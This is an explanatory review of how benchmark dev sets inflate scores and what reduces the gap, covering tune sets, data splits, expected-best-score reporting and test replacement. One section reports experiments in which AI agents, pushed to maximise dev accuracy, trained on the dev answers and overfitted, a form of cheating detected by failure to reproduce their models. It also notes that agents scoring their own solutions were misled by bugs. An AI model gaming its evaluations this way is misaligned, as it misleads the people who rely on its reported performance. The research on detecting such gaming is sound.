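The formula for the best of many runs also predicts small gaps in these experiments. The smallest dev set had 5,000 examples, which gives a standard error of 0.34 points at 94% accuracy, so the best of 300 independent versions would have a dev score only about one point too high. The size of the dev sets could therefore explain the close match between dev and test scores even if the strategies had been long.

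### One bit of feedback

Bertran and colleagues then told the explorer only whether each experiment's model had beaten the previous best, without giving its score. This is a stricter form of Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which publishes a rounded score after each clear improvement.

On all eight datasets, the explorers did as well as or slightly better on the test data than those that saw full scores. They evidently used the scores mainly to tell whether a change had helped, and the useful changes were large enough to show up as a simple yes.

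One bit of feedback also gives a much tighter limit on the gap between dev and population scores, because few histories are possible. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 experiments and at most seven improvements. The first experiment always counts as an improvement, so a history with seven is determined by which 6 of the other 49 experiments succeeded. That gives about 14 million possible histories, fewer than the number of possible two-token strings. With 5,000 dev examples, the seventh winner's dev score is within 4.7 points of its population score, and the first winner's is within 2.4. These limits apply to the explorer's own models, whereas the limit for short descriptions covers only the rebuilt models.

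On the five tasks that measure plain accuracy, a sharper version of the calculation gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points. Dev and test scores differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, always within the margins. Where the margins of an early and a late model did not overlap, the improvement was real.

### Agents told to maximise the dev score

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the explanation fail. They told the explorers that the only objective was to maximise dev accuracy and gave them the dev examples with answers. For some tasks they shrank the dev set, in one case to 200 examples, or added wrong labels that a model could gain from memorising.

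The agents often overfitted. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the dev score was more than 10% better than the test score in relative terms, for example above 88% when the test score was 80%. In every task, the agents had trained on the dev examples, either mixed into the training data or separately at the end.

These gains disappeared when reproducers rebuilt the models from descriptions of up to 128 tokens. A reproducer without the dev set cannot train on it, even if instructed to. Failure to reproduce was a good detector of this kind of cheating. The reproducer's dev score fell more than 5% short of the explorer's at all 38 overfitted checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64.

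It is weaker evidence about ordinary overfitting, where a builder sees only scores and gradually settles on settings that happen to suit the dev set. Those settings can fit into a short description, so a reproducer would copy them and get the same chance fit to the dev set. Bertran and colleagues say that they did not try to model every subtle form of overuse.

### Why these results are compatible

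How much a short strategy limits overfitting depends on the size of the dev set. In the search by Aggarwal and colleagues, the dev set was effectively six models. There are about 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks out of 107, so specifying one choice takes about 91 bits, less information than six tokens carry. But with so many choices, it is easy to find one that matches six known results almost perfectly. With 20,000 dev examples, the same 91 bits could shift the score by only a few points.

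The argument also assumes that every score comes from the same reliable measurement. Bertran and colleagues scored all models on a fixed dev set that the agents could not see. The agents that Toledo and colleagues studied scored their own solutions, and a bug or an easy split can make even a simple, poor solution look excellent. Once Hambardzumyan and colleagues fixed the scoring, long searches on one dev set did little harm, which agrees with the results of Bertran and colleagues.

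The studies also measure different things. Bertran and colleagues compared models' dev and test scores, which were often within a point or two of each other. On a crowded Kaggle leaderboard, a difference that small can decide whether a model wins a medal, so a small dev-test gap can accompany a noticeable loss of medals.

These experiments do not test the case that matters most for many language benchmarks, in which an agent tunes for a long time on a dev set of a few hundred to a thousand examples and sees only reliable scores. In the ordinary runs of Bertran and colleagues, every dev set had at least 5,000 examples, and in the runs with smaller dev sets, the agents could train on the answers.

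## What reduces the gap?

A builder can shrink a dev-test gap without gaining anything, as Brilliantov and colleagues did by starting all their agents' attempts from the same simple solution. A remedy is worthwhile only if it helps builders make better systems or gives them a more accurate idea of how good their systems are.

### A separate set for early stopping

With early stopping, researchers use the same dev examples to choose a version of a network and then to evaluate it. Van der Goot argues that this has driven researchers to use the test set to compare designs. If the dev scores of ten designs are all inflated, the test set looks like a fairer basis for comparison, but repeated use makes it unreliable sooner.

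To check for such a trend, van der Goot drew 100 random papers from each of the 2010 and 2020 proceedings of ACL, a leading NLP conference, and counted how many new models each paper evaluated on test data. Half of the 2010 papers evaluated fewer than four, but only a quarter of the 2020 papers did. The count left out baselines, repeated runs with other random seeds and results in appendices.

Van der Goot proposes adding a fourth set, the tune set, for deciding when to stop training, which leaves the dev set for comparing versions. An experiment compared this setup with the usual one on two parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences, in nine languages. Each language had 1,000 sentences for each of the tune, dev and test sets. In the usual setup, the parsers also trained on the tune sentences, and the dev set was used to choose both the stopping point and the settings.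 In the new setup, the tune set was used to choose the stopping point and the dev set to choose the settings. The tune sentences were then added to the training data for the final model.

The test scores hardly differed. With the tune set, one parser scored an average of 0.13 points lower and the other 0.07. The largest change in any language was a loss of 0.79 points on Ancient Greek, and none of the 18 differences was significant. The paper nevertheless concludes that one parser clearly improved with the tune set, which its own results contradict.

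A separate tune set gives a more conservative dev score. In the usual setup, the parsers scored 0.8 and 0.9 points higher on dev than on test, averaged over the languages. With the tune set, they scored 0.5 and 1.4 points lower on dev than on test. Part of this reversal comes from the 1,000 extra training sentences that the final models received, so the reversal overstates how much bias the tune set removed. Developers can also study errors on the dev set more safely when they have not used it to guide every training run.

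Holding out an additional set leaves less data for training. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lévesque, covering 118 datasets, in which using such a set for the final choice produced worse models. Returning the tune examples to the training data at the end, as van der Goot did, recovers most of the loss but requires another round of training.

### Random splits and shared documents

A tune set does not help if a whole field has adapted to one split of the data. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, looked for such adaptation in part-of-speech taggers, which label each word as a noun, verb and so on. They chose nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018 that had each claimed a record on the same standard split of Wall Street Journal text, but three would not run.

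On the standard split, the other six taggers ranked in their published order, and every difference was significant under McNemar's test. The test uses only words that one tagger gets right and the other gets wrong. If the taggers are equally good, each should be right on about half of them.

Gorman and Bedrick then trained and tested the taggers on 20 random splits, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for the repeated tests. Most of the ranking held. On the standard split, the Stanford tagger had beaten an older tagger, LAPOS, by 0.13 percentage points, or about 170 of 129,654 words. Its lead was significant in only one of the random splits, and it did worse than LAPOS in two. On a re-annotated version of the same text, it did worse in 14 of the 20 splits. Gorman and Bedrick concluded that its advantage was overfitted to the standard split.

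Random splits have their own weakness, which led to slightly higher scores. Gorman and Bedrick shuffled individual sentences, so sentences from one article could land in both the training and test sets. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in a single training article but only once in the test set. Shuffling spreads such words across both sets, so fewer test words are new to the tagger. Van der Goot argues that the resulting scores are unrealistically high.

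Søgaard and colleagues compared scores on different splits with scores on new samples. They expressed most scores as the share of a random guesser's errors that a system avoids. Across their seven tasks, scores on random splits differed from those on new samples by about 0.17 (root mean square). The difference was about 0.10 for "adversarial" splits, which make the test set as unlike the training set as possible. To build these, they picked a random example and put its nearest neighbours in the test set. Scores on the adversarial splits were still too optimistic on four of the seven tasks.

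*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* later compared the strengths of each kind of split. It trained four models to divide words into meaningful parts, such as "avocado" and "s", in 19 languages. It set aside a new sample of words, split the rest into training and evaluation sets, and compared scores on the evaluation set and the new sample. The table shows the strongest model's average F1 and how often all four models ranked in the same order on both sets.

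| New sample | Split of the other words | F1, evaluation set | F1, new sample | Order kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 80 | 80 | 91.5% |
| Random | Adversarial | 76 | 79 | 90.3% |
| Adversarial | Random | 80 | 65 | 78.7% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 67 | 59 | 75.8% |

Random splits ranked the models slightly more reliably in both cases, but they overestimated the score by 15 points when the new words were unlike the old ones. Random splits can therefore be used to choose between two designs, but estimating how well a design will do on unfamiliar text requires a harder split. The ranking advantage is only one to three percentage points, and word lists have no documents that a split could divide, so this experiment does not settle van der Goot's objection.

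One way to limit the leak is to shuffle whole documents. *Penn-Helsinki Parsed Corpus of Early Modern English* (2021) describes eight splits of a collection of historical English texts that keep every source text within one set and balance three historical periods. The 448 files come from only 232 texts, which limited the possible splits, but 209 of the texts appear in at least one dev or test set.

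All of these designs multiply the computation needed for training. Gorman and Bedrick needed a large computing cluster to retrain their one neural tagger 20 times. If the test answers are hidden, only the organisers can fully adopt these designs.

### Reporting how many versions a builder tried

Readers can correct a dev score for the selection effect only if they know how many versions the researchers compared, which papers rarely report. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, checked 50 random papers from a 2018 conference and found that 24% reported dev accuracy and 10% reported the number of trials.

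They proposed that researchers publish the expected best dev score for every number of trials up to the number they ran. This takes no extra experiments. Suppose a builder tries five random settings and gets dev scores of 76, 78, 79, 80 and 82. To estimate what two trials would have produced, imagine drawing two of the five scores, with repeats allowed, and keeping the higher. There are 25 equally likely draws. The higher score is 82 in nine of them, 80 in seven, 79 in five, 78 in three and 76 in one, so the average is

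(9 × 82 + 7 × 80 + 5 × 79 + 3 × 78 + 1 × 76) / 25 = 80.1

In general, with B scores sorted from lowest to highest, the i-th score gets the weight (i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ for n trials.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average. It can draw the same run twice, which counts as two trials but gives only one chance at a good score. Their correction uses only the ten pairs of different runs. The higher score is 82 in four pairs, 80 in three, 79 in two and 78 in one, so the corrected estimate is 80.4.

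| Trials | Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| 2 | 80.1 | 80.4 |
| 3 | 80.7 | 81.1 |
| 4 | 81.0 | 81.6 |
| 5 | 81.3 | 82.0 |

In one of their simulations, with 25 runs per model, the bias caused the original estimate to rank the weaker of two text classifiers first. They also found that the usual 95% interval around the estimate, computed by resampling the runs, contained the true value only about 70% of the time for 20 trials.

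The correction has a drawback too, because it makes the estimate vary more from one set of runs to the next, as Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. They ran 100 trials each of two text classifiers, then repeatedly drew 15 to 30 of those trials to simulate a builder who had run only that many. The corrected estimate picked the worse classifier more often than the original did, and they still recommend the original. For the full number of trials, the corrected estimate is the best observed score, so their result is also evidence against the common habit of comparing best scores.

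Plotting expected dev score against the number of trials can change a conclusion. In grading the sentiment of film reviews, when both models had fewer than ten trials, a simple statistical model had a higher expected dev score than a neural network, but with more trials it had a lower one. For BiDAF on SQuAD, Dodge and colleagues needed 55 trials and 18 days of computing on one GPU before the expected best score matched the published one.

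Luck in selecting the best version still inflates the expected best score. Reporting it helps because readers learn the number of trials and can calculate that the best of 55 equally good versions gains at most about one point from luck on SQuAD's dev set. The method also assumes that the builder drew the settings at random. If someone adjusts settings by hand after each result, the draws are not independent and the curve has no clear meaning.

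Dodge and colleagues also asked leaderboards to show dev scores beside test scores, so that anyone rebuilding a system can check their version without using up a test submission. Van der Goot notes that the 2020 edition of the same conference asked authors to report a dev score for each test result.

### Languages without a dev set

A dev set can also make the test score too optimistic if the people who will use the method won't have one. Research on languages with little labelled data often has this problem. *Towards Realistic Practices In Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (Kann, Cho and Bowman, 2019) lists experiments on modernising historical spelling that trained on 5,000 examples and used 12,000 to 46,000 more to decide when to stop training. A real project would put most of those examples into training.

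Kann and colleagues tested an alternative that takes the stopping point from other languages. If the best dev scores come after 14 epochs in one language and 18 in another, the model for a third language is trained for 16. They applied this method to published experiments on three tasks and compared its test accuracy with that of ordinary early stopping.

| Task | Datasets | Own dev set | Other languages |
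|---|---|---|---|
| Inflecting words | 103 | 51.3 | 50.0 |
| Modernising spelling | 10 | 74.9 | 74.2 |
| Converting names between scripts | 5 | 21.8 | 22.3 |

The average differences are small, but single languages can differ a lot. For inflecting words in Azeri, early stopping on Azeri dev data led to epoch 217 and a score of 64%, while using the other languages to pick the epoch led to epoch 324 and a score of 46%. The 46% is closer to what a project without Azeri dev data could expect. Kann and colleagues accept that the usual practice may be good enough for comparing methods under equal conditions, as long as nobody relies on the absolute scores.

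Van der Goot describes a similar proposal by Artetxe and colleagues for systems that transfer from one language to others. Developers would tune on the dev set of a single target language and report test results on the other target languages.

### Separate dev scores for familiar and new material

Most of SGP-DST's drop from dev to test on SGD came from the larger share of unseen services in the test set. Builders can keep separate dev scores for seen and unseen services and weight them by the mix they expect in use.

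Where organisers have not marked what is new, a builder can make a second dev set that is deliberately different from the training data. The 19-language experiment suggests that such a set could predict scores on new data better than a random one. Four models trained on random splits scored 80, 69, 66 and 55 on random evaluation sets, but 65, 52, 52 and 41 on adversarial new samples, a drop of 14 to 17 points. The same four designs scored 67, 55, 55 and 44 on adversarial evaluation sets, only two or three points above the new-sample scores. The experiment favours the method, however, because the researchers built the adversarial evaluation sets and the new samples with the same procedure, and real new material may differ in other ways.

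The number of distinct groups limits this remedy more than the number of examples does. Zheng and colleagues' scores on SGD's new services varied so widely that a benchmark builder would need about 50 such services, not eight, to reduce the standard error of the average to 2 points.

### Larger dev sets

The selection effect shrinks as the dev set grows. Schneider and colleagues estimated by how much, using searches of 500 random settings on small tabular datasets. Their statistical model separates the effects of data size, learning method and way of measuring dev performance. The table starts from a simple linear method with 500 examples, a fifth of them used as the dev set, and changes one factor at a time. The loss in the fourth column is how much worse the chosen setting did on test data than the best setting tried.

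| Examples | Dev measurement | Dev-test gap | Loss from the choice | Models trained per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | One held-out fifth | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | One held-out fifth | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5,000 | One held-out fifth | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 500 | Each fifth in turn | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 500 | Each fifth in turn, five times over | 0.2 | 0.3 | 25 |

More data and repeated measurement both reduce the gap and lead to better choices. Five-fold cross-validation, which holds out each fifth of the data in turn, takes little compute for small tables but multiplies the compute needed to train a large network by at least five.

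The same study also shows that a gap can grow even as the chosen settings improve. Drawing a new held-out fifth for every setting, instead of using one for the whole search, widened the gap by 5.5 points on one measure of ranking quality, but the chosen settings were 0.6 points closer to the best available. A setting that happens to suit a fixed dev set keeps its advantage throughout the search, while new draws give other settings a chance to be lucky too. The benefit was specific to that measure and to scoring each setting on a single held-out fifth. Over all conditions, redrawing made overtuning slightly more common.

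Labelling enough examples to detect small improvements is expensive. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, write that a few thousand examples can usually detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81%. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same share of errors, takes about a hundred times as many. They estimated the cost of a set of 500,000 examples with ten labels each. At 45 seconds per label and a minute to write each example, the work would take about 71,000 hours and cost over a million dollars at $15 an hour. They consider this estimate optimistic because careful annotators would work more slowly.

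### Submission limits and hidden scoring

Limiting submissions slows overfitting to a hidden test set, but it does little to reduce the inflation that comes from picking a team's best score. By the formula for equally good, independent versions, cutting a team's submissions from 100 to 10 on a test set of 1,000 questions lowers the inflation of its best score only from 3.2 to 1.9 points. Limits help more when builders use each score to adjust their next version, because the possible inflation then grows much faster with the number of submissions. The Ladder and one-bit feedback instead limit the information in each score.

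Hiding the dev answers and scoring every attempt centrally helped an AI agent that built on its earlier attempts (Hambardzumyan et al., 2026). The same steps made no clear difference in a test of independent attempts (Brilliantov et al., 2026).

### Replacing the test set

A new test set removes any advantage developers gained from what they learned about the old one. The machine translation competition WMT adds new test data every year, so older sets can be used for development. Scores from different years cannot be compared unless someone reruns the old systems on the new data, because the new data may be harder, as it apparently was for SQuAD and ImageNet.

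On Dynabench, a benchmark platform, people look for examples that current models get wrong, and these become the new test. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a promising way to expose weaknesses, but warns that it can overemphasise rare cases and that annotators may concentrate on a few flaws of one model.

Bowman and Dahl object that a test made only of questions a reference model got wrong rewards other models for being different from it. Suppose two models each answer 90% of ordinary questions correctly and make unrelated mistakes. If the first is the reference model, it scores 0% on the test and the second scores 90%, although they are equally good. A developer could exploit this by avoiding the reference model's training data. Bowman and Dahl would keep a conventional benchmark for everyday development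 and occasionally hold adversarial contests in which people compare how hard each system is to fool.
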